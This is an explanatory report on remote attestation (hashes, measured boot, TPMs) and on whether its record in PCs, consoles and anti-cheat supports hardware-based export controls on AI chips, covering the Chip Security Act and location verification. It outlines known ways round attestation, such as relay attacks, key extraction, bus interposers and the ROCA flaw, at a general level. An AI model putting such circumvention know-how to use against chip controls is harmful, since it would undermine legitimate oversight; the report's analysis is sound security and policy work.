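# Remote Attestation in PCs, Phones, Consoles and Anti-Cheat as Precedent for Governing AI Chips

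## How a device proves its state to a distant server

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant server what it is and what software it has started. The device produces a signed statement about itself, the server checks it, and the result determines what the device may do next. An employer can use it to keep a tampered laptop off the company network, and a game publisher can use it to keep a modified PC out of a match. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1*, from the industry body that writes specifications for PC security chips, defines attestation as establishing that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software that nobody has modified without permission.

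A server cannot verify a computer's state simply by asking it. Garrett points out in *What does Remote Attestation buy you?* that a computer's answers can be trusted only if it runs trustworthy code, which is what the server is trying to establish. Malware can send the same answer a clean machine would. The answer therefore has to come from a part of the machine that the suspect software cannot alter, in a form that the software cannot forge.

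### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same number as the first. A hash therefore serves as a file's fingerprint, and engineers call the hash of a piece of software a measurement.

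A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly that message. In attestation, the private key is called the attestation key, and it sits in protected hardware inside the device.

A signature shows that some key signed a message, but not whose key it was. To show that, a device also presents a certificate, which is a statement, signed by someone else, that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. Certificates form a chain in which the chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs one for the device. A server that has only the maker's root public key can then check millions of devices it has had no earlier contact with. If a device's key leaks, the maker revokes its certificate by publishing a notice that it should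 no longer be trusted.

### The root of trust, Secure Boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. The first code, which on many chips is a Boot ROM fixed in the silicon, loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each stage can check the next, but nothing runs before the first code to check it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how attestation systems fit together, uses the name "roots of trust" mostly for components like this. The device generates no evidence about them, so somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. A fault in a root of trust affects every later stage, and if the fault is in a Boot ROM, no update can fix it.

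Secure Boot and measured boot both follow this chain of stages, and people often confuse them. Under Secure Boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and starts it only if it was signed with an approved key. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next, records the hash and starts the code whatever the hash is. On a PC the record goes into the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that cannot stop code from running. A PC with only measured boot will therefore start a malicious bootloader, though it will record the bootloader's hash. Secure Boot alone will block the bootloader, but it gives a distant server no evidence that Secure Boot was switched on.

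The record has to survive the software it describes. For this reason software cannot write a chosen value into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only extend them, by the rule

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two numbers end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on. A boot with three components gives r1 = H(0 || firmware), then r2 = H(r1 || bootloader), then r3 = H(r2 || kernel), and r3 is what the device later reports.

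A toy example shows the effect, with two-digit fingerprints and a hash H that is the remainder after dividing the joined number by 97.

| Component | Fingerprint, normal boot | Register, normal boot | Fingerprint, altered bootloader | Register, altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 0041 → 41 | 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Bootloader | 27 | 4127 → 53 | 28 | 4128 → 54 |
| Kernel | 68 | 5368 → 33 | 68 | 5468 → 36 |

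The kernel is the same in both boots, but the final value changes from 33 to 36 because each result feeds into the next. The altered bootloader cannot remove its own fingerprint, which the firmware added to the register before the bootloader ran. In this toy version, an attacker could load one more component with fingerprint 22 and return the register to 33, since 3622 also leaves a remainder of 33. With a real hash function nobody can find such a component, and the whole scheme depends on that.

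One number cannot show which component changed, so the device also keeps a log of every measurement. The log needs no special protection, because a server can replay it through the formula and compare the result with the register value that the hardware signed. If the two differ, the log is false. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, which describes the company's Azure cloud servers, explains that forging a log is hard because software can only read or extend the TPM's registers.

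### One attestation, step by step

The party that checks the statement is the verifier. An exchange between it and a device runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The device's protected hardware uses the attestation key to sign the nonce together with the current register values. The device returns the signature, the log and its certificates.
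3. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it has just sent. A recording of an older, honest answer fails at this point.
4. It checks the signature, follows the certificates up to a root key that it already trusts, and looks for each certificate on the revocation list.
5. It replays the log and compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints of software that it accepts.
6. It grants or refuses something: a network connection, a decryption key, a place in a game.

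Windows follows this pattern closely. Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes a cloud service that replays the log, confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM and checks that the expected security features are on. Its report then goes to a second service, which applies rules set by an employer's administrator and allows or denies access. Birkholz and colleagues call these two roles the verifier and the relying party, but one machine can fill both, and "verifier" then refers to the two roles together.

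A device's evidence has to be checked on a different machine. Google's guide for Android developers, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, warns against validating certificates on the phone that produced them, since a compromised phone could accept any certificate. Call of Duty's 2025 *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* says the game uses Microsoft's servers to check PCs, and contrasts this with games in which the PC checks itself and cheating software can fake a passing result.

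Even when the exchange works perfectly, comparing a device's software with reference values shows only that the software is on an approved list. A program with an undiscovered flaw can also be on that list, so the word "trusted" suggests more than the exchange establishes. Birkholz and colleagues write of devices in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

### Blocking, reporting, identifying, enforcing

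Discussions of attestation tend to merge four functions: blocking unapproved software on the device, reporting the device's state to a server, identifying the particular device, and enforcing a consequence. Engineers can build each of these separately, and attackers can defeat them separately.

Azure's servers combine all of them. Secure Boot on each server blocks unapproved low-level software, and the signed boot log lists what started. A server that passes receives credentials that only it can unlock, which identify it from then on. According to Microsoft, if a server fails, Azure cuts off all its communication and keeps it out of service until engineers have investigated.

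Other systems have only some of these. A device can refuse to run unsigned software without ever contacting a server. A serial number identifies a device without showing what software it runs. Proof of a device's state, in turn, may not show which device it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer.

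A verifier can enforce its checks only if the device needs something the verifier can withhold, such as network access for a cloud server or opponents for an online shooter. A machine that does its work offline loses nothing if it fails a check or never responds to one.

One way round this is to put the consequence inside the device. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer in protected hardware that forces a reboot unless fresh attestation results keep arriving. The expiring operating licences in some proposals for AI chips work similarly. Another way is to lock a secret to particular register values, so that the hardware releases it only after an approved boot. The Trusted Computing Group calls this implicit attestation, because a device shows its state by using the secret. Neither design needs a server to monitor the device constantly, but both leave the enforcing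 mechanism in the possession of whoever has the machine.

### What a valid statement does not prove

A nonce proves that the device signed after the verifier asked, but the measurements it signed may be old. The device may have taken them at boot, weeks earlier, and breaking into a running program afterwards does not change the boot record. Measuring again at intervals helps only in part, because malware can arrive after one check, do its work and erase itself before the next. *CASU* (2022), a design for small embedded devices, describes this time-of-check to time-of-use problem as common to all remote attestation techniques. *CASU* solves it for its own devices by having hardware block every change to program memory except an authorised update. That is feasible on a simple sensor but much harder on a machine whose owner expects to install programs.

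A valid statement also does not prove that the device that answered is the device in use. In a relay attack, software on a tampered machine passes the verifier's request to a clean machine elsewhere, whose genuine hardware signs it, and then returns the answer as its own. The nonce does not prevent this, because the clean machine signs the fresh nonce. Parno's 2008 paper *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* called this a "cuckoo attack" and traced it to the certificate, which guarantees that a key belongs to a genuine TPM but does not show which computer that TPM is in.

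Timing the answer could not reliably expose a relay, because the delay a relay adds was small next to the half second or more that TPMs of the day took to produce a signature. Parno calculated that light could circle the earth about four times in that period. Cutting the network connection does not help if the attacker has already extracted a key from a TPM and copied it to the tampered machine. The verifier can detect the attack if it already knows, from a source it trusts, which key belongs in which machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for attesting applications, still lists resistance to relays among its four security requirements.

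Two recent designs address this problem for cloud servers with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep code and data from the rest of the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) ties the processor's statement to a second one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the organisation that runs the servers signs a certificate for each processor's unique number, which adds about five milliseconds to a check. Both designs rely on the organisation that holds the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* relies on the provider's concern for its reputation, and *TEE Anchor* does not cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. This is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, but it does not help a verifier who doubts the cloud company itself.

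Rezabek and colleagues note that attestation of these protected environments certifies what code is running but not where. To learn the location, the verifier needs a separate measurement, usually of how fast the device answers servers at known places. Signals in glass fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 0.79 milliseconds of the request, the device is at most 79 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test in which 168 measuring points placed a cloud graphics chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The nearest point had a reply time of 0.79 milliseconds. Measurements to 30 other reference points narrowed the location only to a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometres, so precision depends on having a server close by. An owner can make the chip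 seem farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make the signal travel faster. But copying the attestation key to a machine nearer the server would defeat this method.

### The attacker who owns the device

Several of these problems depend on who has the hardware. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an attacker on the network, who can intercept and change messages, from a "man at the end", who has the device and can tamper with its hardware and software without restriction.

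Cryptography protects well against an attacker on the network. The nonce makes old recordings useless, the signature exposes any alteration, and getting past either would mean breaking mathematics that has withstood decades of attempts. The owner does not need to break the mathematics, because they have the chip that holds the key. They can open the chip, attach probes, or disturb its power supply until it makes an exploitable error, a technique called fault injection. If this destroys the chip, they can buy another and try again. According to Birkholz and colleagues, in many cases the user or owner must not be able to modify the attesting hardware or extract its keys, and high security requires specialised hardware that resists such physical attacks.

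Manufacturers often choose not to pay for protection against physical attacks. Parno reports that TPMs became cheap partly because their designers secured them only against software attacks, so nobody can rely on a TPM that an adversary physically holds. Much more expensive processors have a similar limit. Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks on server processors that use a device placed on the memory connection and cost under $1,000. Intel and AMD both exclude this class of attack from the protection they promise.

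Once an attacker with physical access has broken one device, other owners may need no special skill to use the result. Anyone with one extracted attestation key can use ordinary software to produce valid statements on any number of machines until the maker discovers the leak and revokes the key. A flaw in a Boot ROM makes every device of that model vulnerable, which security engineers call a class break.

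The same protocol can therefore be strong in one setting and weak in another. Microsoft owns Azure's servers, runs the verifier and wants the check to succeed; its adversary is an intruder. When a game publisher checks a player's PC, the possible adversary is the player, who owns the machine, has it at home and may want the check to fail. Collins and colleagues observe that the designers of many defences against such an attacker expect them to slow or deter attacks, not to prevent them completely. How long a defence holds and how much it costs to get past then matter more than whether anyone has ever broken it.

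## Stating the claim about AI chips and choosing the test

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one reported smuggling case. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Anyone can register such a company within days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators can take years to expose it. Several proposals would therefore build part of the enforcement into the chip, and their supporters cite phones, PCs and games as evidence that this can work.

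### What CNAS claimed

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) makes the argument from precedent most plainly. The think tank wrote that much of the functionality needed to govern AI chips is already widely deployed on various chips, including leading AI chips. It gave three examples: iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use the TPM to prevent cheating.

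These examples differ from one another. When an iPhone blocks an app, it is restricting software, not reporting to a remote server. Google uses remote attestation on its own machines, as Microsoft does in Azure. Only the games use it to check a device against its owner's interests, and an owner who fails the check loses only a place in a match.

CNAS acknowledged that companies do not typically design commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced adversary with physical access, so it said the technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them to enforce export controls. It used "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation.

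How much hardening a chip needs depends on where it will be used, and CNAS considered minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The names seem to describe how far an owner would go to tamper with a chip and how much the owner must hide it. On this reading, few owners in a minimally adversarial setting would try anything serious. A covert adversary would tamper with a chip but must avoid being caught, perhaps because inspectors visit. An open adversary can take chips apart in a laboratory and does not care who finds out.

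The sequence CNAS proposed fits this reading. Chip makers could first release firmware with an early form of operating licence. They could then make chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves permanent marks. This may be enough where someone can occasionally inspect the hardware. Tamper-proof chips would come later and make inspections less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

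Consumer devices fit awkwardly into this scheme. Nobody inspects homes, so the owner of a games console can attack it as openly as a government laboratory could, but on a small budget. A cloud company in Malaysia may have a large budget but still need to hide what it does. Consoles are therefore much better evidence of what happens without inspections than of what attackers can do with a large budget.

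By December 2024 CNAS had become more cautious. Its working paper repeated the iPhone, Google and TPM examples, but changed "much" of the functionality to "some" and said the technologies now needed to be "significantly" hardened. CNAS also called such mechanisms underexplored on high-performance AI hardware. Citing the precedents without these qualifications overstates CNAS's claim.

### Location checks and operating licences

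Two proposals recur in this debate, and they need different things from attestation.

In the version of location verification that CNAS describes, servers in key regions periodically send each chip a short message (a ping) and time its reply. A rough location is often enough. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it is not in mainland China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

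The timing of a reply is useful only if the verifier knows which chip sent it. Each chip therefore needs its own attestation key, the manufacturer needs a record of which key went to which buyer, and the chip has to sign a fresh nonce every time. The verifier also needs confidence that nobody has copied the key to another machine, but it does not need a full account of the software on the chip.

A ping also carries no penalty. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, but it may also have broken down or be in storage, so someone has to go and check.

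An operating licence makes a chip slow down or stop unless it holds a current, signed permission from its manufacturer or a regulator. In the January 2024 design, a security module on the chip requires a new licence at regular intervals. The December paper describes a variant, called offline licensing, in which the chip uses up the licence as it works. For example, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would exhaust a licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations after 30 days of continuous use. If it ran half the time, the licence would last 60 days.

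With a licence, the chip does much of the checking itself. It must verify the issuer's signature and confirm that the licence names that particular chip, so that the owner cannot copy the licence to other chips. It also needs a usage counter that the owner cannot reset, and a Secure Boot process that allows only firmware that enforces the limit. At renewal, the issuer can use attestation to verify the chip's identity and firmware, and can refuse to sign the next licence until the owner installs a security update.

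A thief who extracts the attestation key defeats location verification even if the firmware is intact. Operating licences can fail while the key stays secret, because an owner who gets modified firmware past Secure Boot can switch off the limit and never needs another licence. Consumer devices have had both kinds of failure, so it matters which kind a given precedent involved.

### The Chip Security Act

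Congress is close to requiring some way of checking on exported chips, though not operating licences. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six other members (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). That version would have required location verification before export, according to PolicySoup's summary (*Chip Security Act*). On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

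The rewritten bill is much less specific about technology. In the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June, the Secretary of Commerce has one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. Four kinds qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for every chip
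- location verification by ping, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Here, "attestations" means a company's declaration about its stock, which the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes as a legal attestation. Such a declaration does not require a chip to sign anything. Commerce could carry out the whole Act with auditors and company declarations, and the record of phones and consoles would then have little bearing on it.

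If Commerce chooses pings, it will probably have to use the hardware that chips already contain. Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to require location verification that involves physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms such as a kill switch that may hinder a chip's functionality. An operating licence is such a mechanism. The text does not forbid these measures outright.

The timetable has also loosened. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the March text with the original 2025 bill and finds that the deadline for basic mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year. Enhanced mechanisms could take about four years, and the Secretary "may" require them, where the original had "shall". Rehman disclaims legal experience, but the changes are visible in the wording. The March text also required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location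 they could not confirm, while under the June text the rule only "may include" that duty.

The bill would require Commerce to estimate what it would cost to tamper with the chips or circumvent the protections "at-scale", a figure that the public debate lacks. Commerce would have to produce the estimate within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that. The Congressional Budget Office expects the government's work under the bill to need ten extra employees and $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That sum excludes what chip makers would spend on the mechanisms, because under federal budget rules a condition attached to an export licence does not count as a mandate on business.

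By July 2026, a move was under way to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the defence package, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed to attach the three bills, and Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, however, congressional leaders had yet to release the final package, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

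### The dispute over feasibility

When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said the necessary technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, and in March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in November. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled that the company's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. Foster co-sponsored the bill and the association's members sell the chips, so both sides have an interest in the answers they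 give.

Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster on at least one point. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre graphics chips and uses operating data and communication delays to check whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

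Location tracking appears to have been run on a large fleet, but neither Foster's recollection nor a deployment among customers who agreed to install the software establishes whether it works against a customer determined to deceive it. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

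The question will become more urgent if Congress decides to require licences for chips. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced graphics chips to have a licence to operate. The licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect.

### Four claims inside one

Both sides of this dispute can be right, because "feasible" covers several claims that need different evidence.

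1. Manufacturers can build attestation into chips cheaply and in large numbers. Sales figures and component prices bear on this, and a working product is nearly enough to prove it.
2. Companies can operate it at scale. This concerns the years after the sale: how often honest devices fail the check, how quickly updates arrive, and whether the manufacturer can revoke a leaked key without cutting off innocent customers.
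3. It resists ordinary owners. The relevant evidence is how many people get past it, what they pay, and how much skill they need once somebody else has found the method.
4. It resists well-funded organisations. Only attacks by people with good laboratories, time and money test this directly, and the most capable attackers rarely publish.

Experience with hundreds of millions of consumer devices can strongly support the claims about building and operating these systems. It is weaker evidence that they would resist a state or a large smuggling network, because the devices' attackers were mostly hobbyists, cheats, pirates and academic researchers. A government can break any protection that a student can break with $200 of equipment, but it may also succeed, or have already succeeded, where students have failed for ten years.

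However, a failure in a consumer product does not automatically carry over to AI chips. The manufacturer may have chosen a cheap component for a cheap device, and a better one may exist. For each case, this report therefore needs to describe what failed and how much the attack cost, rather than just label the product "hacked" or "secure".

### Six measures for every case

The same six measures make it possible to compare a phone with a console or a server.

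| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Kind of bypass | Whether the attacker copied a key, relayed the check to a clean device, altered the boot process, interfered after the check, or avoided the check altogether |
| Time to first public break | The interval from the product's release to the first credible public demonstration |
| Cost | The fixed cost of developing the method, and the further cost for each device |
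| Reach | The share of devices on which the method works, and separately the share on which people have used it |
| Repair | Whether the manufacturer can fix devices already sold, by an update or by revocation, and how long that takes |
| Visibility | Whether the verifier can tell a device with a bypass from an honest one |

Time to first public break can overstate how strong a device is. Someone may have found the method privately years before the public break. A device with few attackers and little worth stealing can also stay unbroken for a decade without being especially strong.

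An attack's cost has to be given as two numbers, the development cost and the cost per chip, because the cheapest method depends on how many chips are attacked. Suppose one method costs $1 million to develop and then $50 per chip, while a second costs $10,000 to develop and then $5,000 per chip. For ten chips, the first method costs $100,050 per chip in total and the second costs $6,000. They cost the same at 200 chips. At 2,400 chips, the number in the Malaysian case, the first costs about $467 per chip and the second about $5,004. A smuggling network might easily pay the $1 million, but a hobbyist never would, so a record made up of hobbyists' attacks could miss the first method completely.

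How much the other numbers matter depends on how easily a breach can be detected. If a stolen key turns up on 500 machines at once, the manufacturer can detect the theft and revoke the key, but a single chip with altered firmware may look exactly like an unaltered one for years.

### Why a bypass count needs a denominator

A company that announces it has blocked 10,000 devices reveals little about how well its protection works. That is 1% of the devices in use if there are a million, but 0.01% if there are a hundred million. The numerator and denominator must also count the same thing, whether accounts, devices or individual checks, because one persistent cheater can use dozens of accounts.

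Even a well-chosen rate covers only detected cases. If a verifier finds 500 bypassed devices, the true number is 1,000 if it catches half of all bypasses and 10,000 if it catches one in twenty. The verifier usually cannot know its detection rate, because it has no record of the bypasses it misses. A rise in the count may therefore mean more bypasses or better detection.

Random inspection gets round part of this problem, because the inspectors choose the devices and do not wait for an alarm. Suppose they pick 1,000 chips at random, examine each one thoroughly and find no bypass. If a share p of all chips had one, the chance of missing it 1,000 times in a row would be (1 − p)^1000. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

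(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The inspectors can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of the chips are bypassed. For any large number of inspections n, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In a fleet of 800,000 chips, a bound of 0.3% would still allow 2,400 bypassed ones, as many as the smuggler took through Malaysia. The bound assumes that inspectors recognise every bypass they come across. If they recognise only half, it doubles to 0.6%, and if they recognise one in ten, it rises to 3%.

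The choice of chips has to be random too. Rehman points out that the Act provides for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, so an owner who knows the date can prepare. Inspectors should also draw their sample from the list of chips sold and count a missing chip as a failure, because a sample taken only from the racks in front of them can't include chips that have already gone to China.

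Even a perfect inspection covers only the day it takes place. The rule of three works if each chip is a separate piece of evidence, as it is when estimating how many chips have a bypass today. But a thousand chips of the same model count as only one piece of evidence about whether the design will hold next year, because a class break makes all of them vulnerable together. The share at risk could go from almost nothing to 100% in the week that someone publishes a bypass method.

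For the design itself, the relevant sample size is years of exposure. If a chip has gone five years without a class break, and the yearly chance of one is constant, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45% a year. After ten years without one, the bound is still 26%. Data on several independent designs would narrow the range faster than more inspections of a single model, and PCs, phones and consoles have had far more time than AI chips to produce such data.

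## Checking the record: TPMs in personal computers

The PC has the longest public record of any consumer device with remote attestation. An industry alliance published the first TPM specification in 2001, and almost every new PC now contains a TPM. Researchers have attacked TPMs for most of that time, and companies have tried to use them to check their own machines.

### Two keys and 24 registers

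A TPM needs two keys for attestation. The first, the endorsement key, is in place when the TPM leaves the factory, and the manufacturer issues a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The key normally doesn't change, so it also identifies the machine. For *TPMScan* (2024), Svenda, Dufka and colleagues collected data from TPMs in several hundred computers, but recorded only the first and last two bytes of each endorsement key to protect the owners' privacy.

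The endorsement key cannot sign quotes, the signed statements that a TPM sends to a verifier. As *Peacock* (2026) explains, the TPM generates a separate attestation key for this, and the verifier has to confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM. The verifier usually encrypts a random secret that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover, and the TPM releases it only if it also holds that attestation key. An owner can use different attestation keys with different services, so those services cannot recognise the machine by comparing keys.

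Early specifications required the TPM to generate its own endorsement key. A TPM on a separate chip usually finds suitable prime numbers in seconds but occasionally takes minutes, which held up whole batches at the factory. Later versions therefore let manufacturers generate the key outside the TPM and inject it. Svenda and colleagues found signs of injected keys in chips from Infineon and Nuvoton, though not in Intel's or AMD's TPMs. Injection creates another place from which keys can leak, because a thief could copy them at the factory without attacking a chip.

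The measurements go into 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), according to Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024). On a PC, registers 0 to 7 cover the boot process, and the measurements in register 7 include whether Secure Boot was on. A quote covers a chosen set of these registers and is accompanied by an event log. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows a log from a PC running Ubuntu Linux with 136 measured entries, and a verifier would have to replay all of them.

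### Separate chips, firmware TPMs and Pluton

A separate TPM is a chip on the motherboard with some protection against tampering, but the wires between it and the processor are exposed. Attackers have read disk-encryption keys from these wires with fairly cheap equipment. Svenda and colleagues also describe a device that sits on the connection and interferes with measurements on their way to the TPM. The TPM then signs a false record with its genuine key, so the attacker does not need to extract the key.

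Other attacks reset the registers while the computer is running, which lets the attacker enter the measurements of an approved boot. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that did this by short-circuiting the chip's pins. Another group did it through a gap in how the TPM 2.0 specification handles sleep mode.

A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected area of the processor. Intel and AMD both supply one, which saves the PC maker the cost of another chip. A firmware TPM has no exposed wires, and probing the inside of a processor would be expensive. However, a flaw in the protected area can expose everything the TPM holds. AMD's version stores its encrypted data in an ordinary memory chip on the motherboard.

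Pluton, which Microsoft designed with processor makers, is dedicated security hardware inside the processor. In principle it avoids the exposed wires of a separate chip and the shared hardware of a firmware TPM, but outsiders can verify little of this. Svenda and colleagues tested two early versions and found that AMD's behaved like the company's older firmware TPM running on slower hardware. RSA key generation was unexpectedly fast, so they suspected that AMD performed it outside Pluton. With a separate chip, they could have settled this by monitoring the wires.

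In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) generally prefer separate chips for private keys that must never leave the TPM. They consider firmware TPMs safer for a disk key with no PIN, because the wires to a separate chip are so easy to eavesdrop on. When the owner is the adversary in attestation, a separate chip protects the attestation key well but can receive false measurements. A firmware TPM is harder to feed false measurements, but a break in the processor's security exposes the key.

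### From "trusted computing" to Windows 11

The TPM's designers faced suspicion from the start. Dave Grawrock chaired the group that wrote the specification. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), he recalled that companies, organisations and governments thought the TPM would do "bad things", a view he called fearmongering.

Some critics objected specifically to remote attestation. brinkmd (2009), in *In other words, DRM from top to bottom*, a reader's comment on a Linux news site, accepted the TPM as a way to encrypt disks but objected that remote attestation depends on a key that the hardware's owner must not know. Such a key lets a company refuse to serve people whose software it dislikes, and they cannot lie about what they run.

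The argument returned in 2021, when Microsoft required TPM 2.0 for Windows 11. secret.club (2021), a security research site, compared the move to Microsoft's earlier Palladium project and the serial number in Intel's Pentium III, both of which privacy groups had opposed. It expected the TPM to restrict video playback. The Free Software Foundation later made a similar claim about streaming services, which Garrett (2025) rejected in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*. Some online games do now require a TPM.

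Early estimates of how many TPMs exist conflict. IEEE Spectrum cites a Trusted Computing Group figure of about 100 million sold in 2007 alone, but the market research firm IDC put the total in PCs and servers at up to 100 million in 2010, according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. *Automatic Analysis of Security Properties of the TPM* (2012) put the number at 300 million, mostly in expensive laptops. The Trusted Computing Group, which promotes the standard, now says that over two billion devices contain a TPM, but that figure is not limited to PCs.

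Thurrott's *Windows 11 Now Has Over One Billion Users* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced on 28 January 2026 that Windows 11 had reached one billion users. This is only a rough guide to the number of PCs with TPMs. heise's *Windows 11 reaches one billion users 150 days earlier than Windows 10* points out that Microsoft did not make clear whether it meant daily users, and some people have installed Windows 11 on machines that do not meet the TPM requirement. Even so, hundreds of millions of PCs must contain a TPM, which is strong evidence that manufacturers can build attestation hardware cheaply and in large numbers.

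It is much weaker evidence that anyone can operate attestation at that scale, because none of these figures counts TPMs whose quotes a server checks. In the talk *TPMs and the Linux Kernel*, Korchagin (2025), an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, said TPM adoption was "quite low", partly because programmers find TPMs hard to use. The best-known use, Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption, does not need a remote verifier. The TPM itself releases the disk key after an approved boot, so the PC does not have to send anyone a quote.

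### The main published breaks

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, told the Black Hat security conference how to extract secrets from a TPM (Robertson 2010, *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*). He had spent six months on a chip from Infineon, the largest TPM maker, stripping its protective layers and tapping the wiring inside. He used a microscope that sells for about $70,000, according to LinuxSecurity.

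Tarnovsky said the method would work on every Infineon chip of the same design. Infineon replied that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer", and the Trusted Computing Group said it had never claimed that physical attacks were impossible. Infineon's reply makes sense for a stolen laptop but is less reassuring for attestation, because an attacker can copy one extracted attestation key to many machines.

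The ROCA flaw, which researchers at Masaryk University and elsewhere disclosed in October 2017, let an attacker compute a private key from the public key alone, without access to the chip. The attack worked because Infineon's software built the prime numbers for RSA keys in a recognisable pattern, according to the discoverers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017). CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) gives a worst case of 17 days and $40,300 of rented computing for a 2048-bit key, and an average of half that. Dark Reading reported 760,000 confirmed weak keys and a possible total 100 to 1,000 times higher, but these included keys from smartcards and other products.

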